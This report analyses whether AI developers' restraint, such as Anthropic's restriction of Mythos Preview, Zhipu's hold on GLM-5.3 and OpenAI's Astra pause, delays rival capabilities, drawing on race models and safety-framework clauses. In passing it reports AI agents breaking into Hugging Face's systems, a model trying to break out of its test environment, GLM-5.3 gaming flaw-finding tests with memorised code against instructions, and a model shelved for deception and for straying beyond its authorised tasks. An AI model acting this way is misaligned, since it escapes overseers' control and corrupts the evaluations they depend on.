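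OpenAI could not have trained a model in response to a rival's in sixteen days, so it must already have been close to the same ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. When two companies exceed a trend in the same month, shared chips and ideas are a likely cause. If so, one company's restraint delays the field very little.

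However, AISI's first comparison understated the gap between the two models because it used an early version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's later tests, a newer version finished the network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also finished an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had done before, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, this newer version is the one Glasswing's members received on 7 April.

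Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). At the trend rate, models would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November. That puts the gap between the two models at about three and a half months of progress, though the intervals are wide enough that the real gap could be much smaller.

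OpenAI soon improved on GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that this version outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was newer than Mythos Preview and modestly better at hacking, on key benchmarks. OpenAI therefore took between 16 and 77 days to catch up with Mythos Preview, depending on how close a match one requires.

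By then, Anthropic had also released the same class of model to the public. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June with safeguards against misuse, alongside Mythos 5 for approved users. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted both models to citizens in mid-June, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

### Zhipu's two-week hold

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Zhipu then published the parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

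*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's two-week restriction with the policy at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The two weeks could help only if Zhipu's partners fixed flaws quickly or its engineers built safeguards that still worked after the model was published. Anthropic later found the safeguards easy to bypass.

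The hold probably delayed wide access to this level of ability by the full two weeks, because no other open-weight model seems to have been close. The best earlier candidate, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, when CAISI assessed it, while Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Two weeks is short, but it is nearly as long as OpenAI took to release GPT-5.5 after Anthropic's announcement.

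### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published its results on 29 September. The table below shows the main figures, as relayed by Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*, beside the scores Zhipu reported in August.

| Test | Tested by | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
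| Full takeover of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% of tasks | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| Finding and confirming flaws on CyberGym | Zhipu | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Overall score on ExploitBench | Zhipu | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so 410 attempts means ten per flaw. If two equally good models each made 410 independent attempts, their totals would typically differ by about ten successes by chance, so a gap of six does not show that Mythos Preview was better. Attempts on the same flaw are not independent, which makes the comparison even less precise. On the 100 open-source tasks, the difference was two. Claude Opus 4.6 and Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero on those tasks, and Anthropic took GLM-5.3's result as a sign that the model had crossed a threshold.

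Anthropic was judging a competitor, and its finding served its own interests. A dangerous open model from China strengthens the case both for restricting Mythos Preview and for the tighter controls on Chinese companies that Anthropic campaigns for. But a company has little commercial reason to say that a free model nearly matches one it considered too dangerous to sell.

The US government's testers reached a broadly similar conclusion. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the government estimated the model was about four months behind the leading American systems. Zhipu published the parameters in late August, so four months earlier was late April, just after Anthropic announced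 Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

Other results show a larger gap. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models, level with those of about February and therefore less capable than Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen reported in Reuters in August that, by Zhipu's own results, GLM-5.3 scored slightly above Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well below it at turning them into attacks.

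The tie on CyberGym is weak evidence about which model is better, because Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Mythos Preview had already scored 83.1% on it in April. ExploitBench is better at distinguishing strong models. Its overall score also gives credit for partial progress, measured in 16 steps. This may be why the models' overall scores differ much more than their counts of complete exploits, although the comparisons also involve different versions of Mythos and different testers.

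GLM-5.3 also did less well on long attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress from closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

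Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded on every run of its three scenarios, its rate would have been 3/13, or 23%. The comparison is rough because the set of scenarios may have changed, but it agrees with AISI's earlier finding that open models trail further on simulated networks than on short tasks.

Memorised code may have inflated some of GLM-5.3's other scores. When Irregular asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, it often reproduced the original code from memory, which could reveal what the testers had changed. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model reproduced the original code even when it was told not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem weakens tests built on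 open-source code in general and does not prove that GLM-5.3 ranks too high.

### How long the restriction delayed others

How long others took to match Mythos Preview depends on who needed the ability and how good a match they required:

| Who could use the ability | Rough match | Days after 7 April | Closer match | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed rival | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 16 | GPT-5.5-Cyber (by 23 June) | At most 77 |
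| The public, through a company's service | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 16 | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | 63 |
| Anyone, with open weights | GLM-5.3 (about 28 August) | 143 | None by October | At least 177 |

In most cases, the delay that Anthropic caused is shorter than these lags. Like any restricted release, this one did not delay the first arrival of the ability. It probably did not delay OpenAI's first match either. GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished on 7 April, so OpenAI would have had little time to learn from Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had put it on sale that day.

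The most natural assumption is that, without the restriction, Anthropic would have started selling Mythos Preview to the public on 7 April. In that case, the restriction delayed public access by 16 days if GPT-5.5 was good enough for the user's purpose, and by about two months otherwise. Someone who wanted the full ability to build attacks had to wait longer, because Fable 5 came with safeguards.

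Anthropic would not have published the model's parameters, so an open-weight equivalent would have come later even if Anthropic had sold the model in April. Of the 143 days for open weights, the restriction caused only the extra time that Zhipu needed because it could not use or copy Mythos Preview.

### What a general launch in April would have changed

Zhipu's release dates suggest a rough limit on how much time copying could have saved. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and, 59 days later, announced GLM-5.3. Both used the same base model, and Abdullahi reports that Zhipu credited all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and to artificial training environments. If that stage took about two months, using outputs from Mythos Preview could have saved at most that much time. For example, if copying had halved the stage, an open-weight match would have arrived about a month sooner,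 in late July instead of late August.

This estimate could be too low, because Zhipu might have used Mythos Preview's outputs to improve an earlier base model or to prepare the base model itself. It could also be too high, because Zhipu found that Fable 5's safeguards hindered its attempt to copy that model's hacking skills. Similar safeguards on an April launch would have left Zhipu less to copy, though Anthropic would have needed to have them ready two months earlier than it released them. The most defensible range for the delay in open weights seems to be zero to two months, though nobody has measured it.

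Anthropic also showed rivals that such a model was possible, and gave them a target, by publishing Mythos Preview's scores in April. Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and the company compared the result with Anthropic's models. Zhipu may have planned this before April, so the announcement's effect on its schedule is unknown. If Anthropic had given the model to defenders without announcing it, rivals might have started later, but a programme with many partners would have been hard to keep secret.

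A general launch would have made more difference to attackers who had no other access to a model of this kind. Epoch AI concluded in June that if Mythos-level ability were widely available, companies would probably have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Sceptics had already pointed out that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. That is some evidence that a launch of Mythos Preview would have been manageable, but GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at building exploits than the version Glasswing's members had. GPT-5.5's launch is also weaker evidence of what would happen if anyone could run such a model privately.

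### What the months were worth

The case for the restriction is that defenders used the time. Epoch AI found that the monthly count of high-severity and critical flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Glasswing, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

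But a great deal of new funding came with the new model, so the rise in the counts does not show how much the model itself contributed. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. The start-up AISLE says that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The developers of curl, a heavily tested library for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was any more advanced than the earlier tools at finding problems.

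Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was more useful for deciding which reported flaws were real and serious. It could show that a flaw was dangerous by building an exploit, which saves human reviewers time. This helps defenders, but Anthropic could also have offered it, and the free use, in a general launch. The added benefit of the restriction was a period in which attackers did not have the same model.

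Finding flaws during that period protects users only if the fixes reach them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. In that gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did in the Firefox tests. A programme that finds thousands of flaws also leads to thousands of fixes, so defenders gain most if they publish and install them before attackers have a capable model. Any fixes not yet installed when Zhipu published GLM-5.3 became more useful to attackers.

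Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, which had reached about the same level and had been available to anyone for over a month with little public sign of harm. Lambert thought an April leak would have caused more security incidents, but would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger. Some people had predicted much worse, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

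But GLM-5.3's first month is weak evidence about the risk in April. By the time Zhipu published the model, defenders had spent more than four months fixing software with Mythos Preview and other models. If few attacks followed, that head start may be one reason. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice and report attacks. Lambert's comparison would be more convincing if an equally capable open-weight model had appeared before defenders had that help.

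A wave of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October", came later in October and included one in the web programming language PHP. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and gave more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. Lambert still expected people to muddle through, and noted that an exploit alone is not enough to cause harm. For example, an attacker who can break into Firefox through a malicious web page still has to get people to visit the page.

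October's events do not settle the dispute, because many of them were reports of flaws rather than attacks. A surge in reports could mean defenders were finding problems before criminals did. It could also mean many dangerous flaws remained after six months of Glasswing, in which case an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers even more to exploit. To choose between these readings, researchers would need to know how many attacks used flaws that AI had found, which models the attackers used, and whether Glasswing's members suffered less than similar organisations outside it.

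Other critics think the argument over Mythos concerns the wrong model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task, such as building difficult exploits, holds back most cybercrime. Criminals could gain more from a less capable model that helps with every stage of an attack and runs privately on their own machines. Zhipu published such a model, GLM-5.2, in June, while Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos. On this view, the restriction delayed the spread of one scarce skill while a more broadly useful set of skills was already spreading.

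Lawfare concludes more generally that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving security. This is probably right about keeping them away permanently. It is a weaker objection to a delay of weeks or months, since better security takes time and Glasswing was an attempt to use that time. The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders fix before the next open-weight model arrives, and on whether they could have fixed as many with the models already on sale.

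## Whether rivals slow down or speed up in response

When one developer holds back, its rivals may work faster to take the lead it has given up. Or they may slow down, because they are less afraid of being overtaken and because caution has started to look normal. In the delay formula, speeding up increases *r*, the time rivals gain, and slowing down can make it negative.

In Loury's model of patent races, the remaining firms speed up when one drops out. But an invention in that model can't hurt the firm that makes it. Economists who model AI races add a catastrophe that would ruin every developer, whichever one caused it. Each developer then has a reason to hurry and a reason to go slowly, and its response to a rival slowing down depends on which is stronger.

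### What race models predict

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known of these models in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety. The teams also differ in how much they mind losing to each other, a quantity called enmity, *e*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone.

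Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team gives up if

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, which leaves a 1 − Δ/*e* risk of disaster, or chooses full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. A team with a small lead takes few precautions.

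If the leader drops out, the risk depends on how far the second team is ahead of the third. If three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and *e* is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the leader drops out, the second team is ahead by 0.3 and the risk falls to 70%. But if the capabilities are 1, 0.7 and 0.6, the risk rises from 70% to 90% when the leader drops out. In both cases the second team becomes more careful once it is no longer chasing the leader, but in the second case it is still much less careful than the leader would have been.

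In the University of Chicago model described in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a firm's restraint makes its rivals more cautious. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each devotes a larger share to speed as more firms join the race. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

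A firm can help itself by slowing down if its rivals believe it will stay slow. Those rivals can then move resources into safety without losing as much of their chance of winning, and UChicago News reports that every firm may end up better off. But rivals are hard to convince, because once they have slowed down, the first firm would gain by speeding up again.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how rivals react using three equal laboratories, each trying to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. When all three race, each spends half, and they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if one of them spends less. The arrival times follow from Gan's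 formula, in which halving research adds only about four months because computing power keeps growing.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Research share its rivals then choose | Months until the rivals arrive | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 | 65% | 40% |
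| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 | 57% | 6% |

Rivals slow down slightly in response. With three equal laboratories, the field-wide delay is only about two months, even if one of them almost stops its research. All of that delay comes from the rivals' reaction, because no laboratory has a lead to give up. If all three kept to the same limit, they would take 69 months to reach the capability.

The rivals can also speed up in this model. When one laboratory drops back, each rival's chance of winning rises. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if its chance of winning was below a half, an extra month's head start now improves that chance by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that for a small change, the rivals slow down only if

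prize ÷ what a laboratory keeps without the prize > *N*(*N* − 2),

where *N* is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, and with five it is 15. A developer's restraint is therefore more likely to make its rivals hurry when there are many of them, unless the reward for winning is enormous.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the other settings so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The table illustrates how a partial reaction works and is not a forecast of its size. Each laboratory also sets one research share for the whole race, so it cannot change that share after seeing a rival stop.

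*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, at least one firm would do better to slow down than to race permanently, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader then advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level and pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The follower races until it catches the leader, and both then pause if they are still close enough to the safe level.

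In this model, a leader's pause does not lead the follower to stop before catching up, but it may lead the follower to stop once it has. If the follower does stop there, the delay could last much longer than the leader's original lead. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pausing are both equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public pause could matter most here, because it might change those expectations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues the converse, that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

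Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that if rivals see a new capability only when a firm deploys it, a firm that breaks a pause can build a lead before anybody responds. A longer lag between development and deployment makes breaking the pause more tempting. This problem already exists, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept models in-house that are much stronger than the ones they sell.

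*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that competitors also react to how the race is going. Participants' willingness to take unsafe steps depended on their opponent's behaviour and on whether they were behind. If developers behave similarly, a leader that pauses reduces some of the pressure on its followers, but the leader may abandon its own caution once they overtake it. The evidence is thin, because these findings came from exploratory analyses of a short game. The risks in the game also fell on the players who took them, whereas a failure by one AI developer could harm everyone.

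A rival may even have been waiting for another developer to release first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay a release to learn from another firm's experience. If the first developer withholds its model, such a rival has nothing to learn from and must either wait longer or take the risk itself.

### Whether rivals believe the warning

A developer that withholds a capability for safety reasons usually says the capability is dangerous. Its rivals have reason to doubt this, since they would lose ground if they believed a false warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, studies two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

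In the model, the laboratories can end up waiting for overwhelming evidence because each fears falling behind. Even a compelling warning may then not get them to act together. A laboratory can make this worse by showing only its most alarming evidence, because its rival learns to trust the evidence less.

How much a rival should believe a developer's warning depends on how much it trusts the developer. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a capability is dangerous. It expects the developer to give a warning whenever the danger is real, but also in half of the harmless cases, to try to slow its competitors. Out of 100 such cases, there would be 20 true warnings and 40 false ones, so the rival should think a warning has only a one-in-three chance of being true. If it expected false warnings in only 5% of the harmless cases, there would be 20 true warnings and four false ones, and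 the chance would rise to 83%.

The paper concludes that warnings are most credible when rivals are close to being able to check the evidence for themselves. But a rival that can nearly confirm the danger in its own models is also close to having the capability, so it is most likely to believe the warning when there is least time left to delay the capability.

Anthropic faced this kind of suspicion in June 2026, when it called for the world to have the option of pausing AI development. Scientific American noted that the call came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and two months after it had declined to release Mythos Preview. Sceptics may see such announcements as a way to invite regulation of frontier AI while Anthropic keeps racing to develop it.

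### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

In its June essay on AI that helps build AI, Anthropic said slowing development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But it worried that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up, which could leave everyone less safe. It thought a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front and would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

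Anthropic offered a conditional commitment, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need to check that nobody was secretly continuing, and Anthropic pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

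Anthropic gives up nothing under the offer until somebody builds a way to check compliance. The offer could still be useful, because rivals who would prefer to slow down now know that Anthropic says it would slow down with them. But if every developer makes the same offer and waits for the others to act first, none of them will slow down.

One objection to Anthropic's argument is that it treats rivals' plans as fixed. If a leading company stopped, governments and competitors would have more reason to believe its warnings than an essay could give them, because the company would be giving up revenue to act on them. The Chicago model supports this objection, since its rivals slow down in response to a commitment they believe. A pause could also force governments to decide whether to let other companies continue, which might begin the deliberation that Anthropic says is missing.

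There are reasons to doubt that rivals would slow down much in response. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a national slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which reported the remark, the Trump administration saw slowing down as a threat in itself. A government with this view might respond to one company's pause by helping the others. A sceptic quoted by Scientific American doubted that even American rivals would cooperate, and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. Fudenberg and Koh list Musk among the company leaders who later spoke in favour of slowing frontier AI development, but a company gives up much less by supporting a common slowdown than by stopping alone.

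Stopping is also becoming more expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of them run for years. A company with such commitments would have to keep paying for chips it was not using for frontier training, unless it could use them to serve customers or resell the capacity. This expense makes a long pause less likely, but it would also make a pause more convincing if one happened.

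Anthropic's claim and the reply to it may both be partly right. Rivals could ignore a pause of a few weeks, which would show little commitment, while a company that paused for a year would show a great deal but would probably have lost its lead by the end. No frontier developer has stopped for long enough to establish how long a leader must pause before others take it seriously.

### Safety policies that loosen when competitors move

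Companies have also written their reactions to rivals into their safety policies. These policies, often called safety frameworks, set the capability levels at which a company must have particular safeguards, and some allow weaker safeguards if a competitor moves first. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found such reasoning in at least six of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025.

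The clauses of the three leading developers differ in what they allow and what they ask for in return:

| Developer and version | When it may relax its requirements | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a model with a High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer |
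| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | The clause covers recommended security levels, which it says are effective only if the whole field applies them |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, and creates a serious risk by lacking equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate it |

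Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the revision rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In the new policy, Anthropic says the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Its original 2023 policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency, and only after consulting the government.

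These clauses can shorten a delay. Suppose a company plans to hold a model back for six months while it improves the safeguards, and a rival releases a similar model without them after two months. The clause may allow the first company to release its model then, four months early. If the rival already sells the capability, the early release may not change when the public first gets access, but two companies would then offer the capability with weak protection instead of one.

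Companies justify the clauses by citing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already use one unprotected model, protecting a second may make little difference. Williams and colleagues explain why this reasoning can increase the total risk, though they accept that it sounds reasonable.

Before responding, a company has to know what its competitor's model can do and how well the competitor protects it. Developers find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, for example, it added stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. Judging a rival's model is even harder, because companies keep some safeguards confidential and may exaggerate their models' abilities.

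Small errors in judging a rival's safeguards can add up. Suppose two companies' safeguards both start at a strength of 100. Each company underestimates the other's by 10% and keeps its own just above that estimate. The first thinks the second is at 90 and moves down to 91. The second then thinks the first is at 82 and moves to 83, after which the first moves to about 76. Each still believes it is the more careful company. OpenAI's requirements to confirm a rival's weakness and to announce any change would help prevent this if OpenAI applied them strictly.

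Even if a developer judges its competitor correctly, a second model can add to the risk. Criminals may not know about the competitor's unprotected model, or may find it harder to use. They may also be able to do more with two models than with either alone. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

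Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

The least careful company can therefore set the standard for every developer. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the other developers adjust their conduct to match. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, and also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision.

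The clauses could discourage companies from being the first to drop their safeguards, a possible advantage that GovAI's brief does not discuss. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. A company gains less by going first if it knows that everyone else will drop their safeguards as soon as it does. For this to work, companies must notice violations quickly and trust one another to return to the stricter standard afterwards. None of the three clauses in the table, as GovAI quotes them, sets out how a company would restore its safeguards.

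### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 were a small test of these arguments. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped some of its research programs from running code or using the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At the time, it was preparing a new model called Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in.

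On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

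A week later, Anthropic took a different position, saying in a 186-page report that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards it described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and said the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the model itself, and said the security work had delayed frontier research. It also said it would update its safety framework, which contains the clause about competitors.

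OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI had by then concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. In one test using very hard or impossible tasks, for instance, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

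The release came 27 days after the first announcement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) only that OpenAI had delayed it by "a certain number of weeks". Like Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, the delay postponed wide access to a model that already existed. Holding back the large training run, however, may have delayed the development of new capabilities, because that run was for future versions of Astra. Any such delay may have been shorter than the hold itself, since OpenAI continued smaller experiments in the meantime.

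OpenAI held back again that autumn. Reuters reported on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

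OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during this period. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, after its own two-week hold, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis.

None of these releases shows that a rival sped up because of OpenAI. The models released in August and September were probably nearly finished when OpenAI announced its pause. A company that changed its plans on 7 August and worked as fast as Zhipu did on GLM-5.3 would have had a new model in early October, a month after Astra went on sale.

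The releases don't show that the rivals refused to slow down. A company can reduce its research spending or add safety checks and still release a model it has already trained. Anthropic's report appeared a week after OpenAI's first announcement, but a 186-page document takes time to write, so Anthropic may have reached its conclusion before it knew what OpenAI would do.

If several laboratories had become more cautious at once, it would have been just as hard to say why. Every major laboratory had recently reported security incidents, and their leaders had already signed a joint statement on "pacing" the frontier. They might have slowed down because of their own incidents, regardless of what OpenAI did.

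Rivals could also easily ignore OpenAI's pause. It was short, it covered only part of the company's work, and OpenAI intended from the start to release the model. OpenAI was responding to a danger from its own systems, so it had good reason to act whatever its competitors did. Helen Toner nevertheless saw the pause as a useful example. In remarks reported by Axios, she said that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, instead of waiting for a fixed period.

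The pause may have affected where researchers chose to work. The delay formula counts staff who leave a cautious developer as a gain for its rivals, but people may also leave a developer they consider reckless. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. The company had already lost its heads of ethics and safety systems. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself. If enough researchers share these concerns, a developer that slows down could keep staff it would otherwise have lost, and its rivals would gain less from its restraint.

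To find out how rivals responded, researchers would need internal records from before and after 7 August. The most useful records would show how much computing power each company gave to making its models more capable, when it planned to start its next large training run, and whether it changed either after hearing about OpenAI's plan.

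## How other voluntary limits have held or eroded

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 ended after a few weeks, before competition had much time to weaken it. Other voluntary limits have had longer to hold or fail. Physicists tried to keep uranium research secret in 1939 and 1940, and biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974. AI companies have restricted facial recognition, work on weapons, and realistic images and cloned voices. Most recently, researchers from several companies have tried to keep models' reasoning in readable text.

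A company may keep a voluntary limit for years without delaying anything if its customers buy the same thing from somebody else.

### Uranium research, 1939 and 1940

Within weeks of learning that uranium atoms can split, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that this might make a bomb possible. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was looking for the same neutrons, and suggested that physicists might keep such results to themselves.

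Joliot's team found the neutrons released when uranium splits and published the result in *Nature* in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had also found them at Columbia University, but had asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. When Szilard's circle proposed a general agreement on secrecy, Joliot replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The Americans then published too. In April, the French team estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. By the end of that month, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium.

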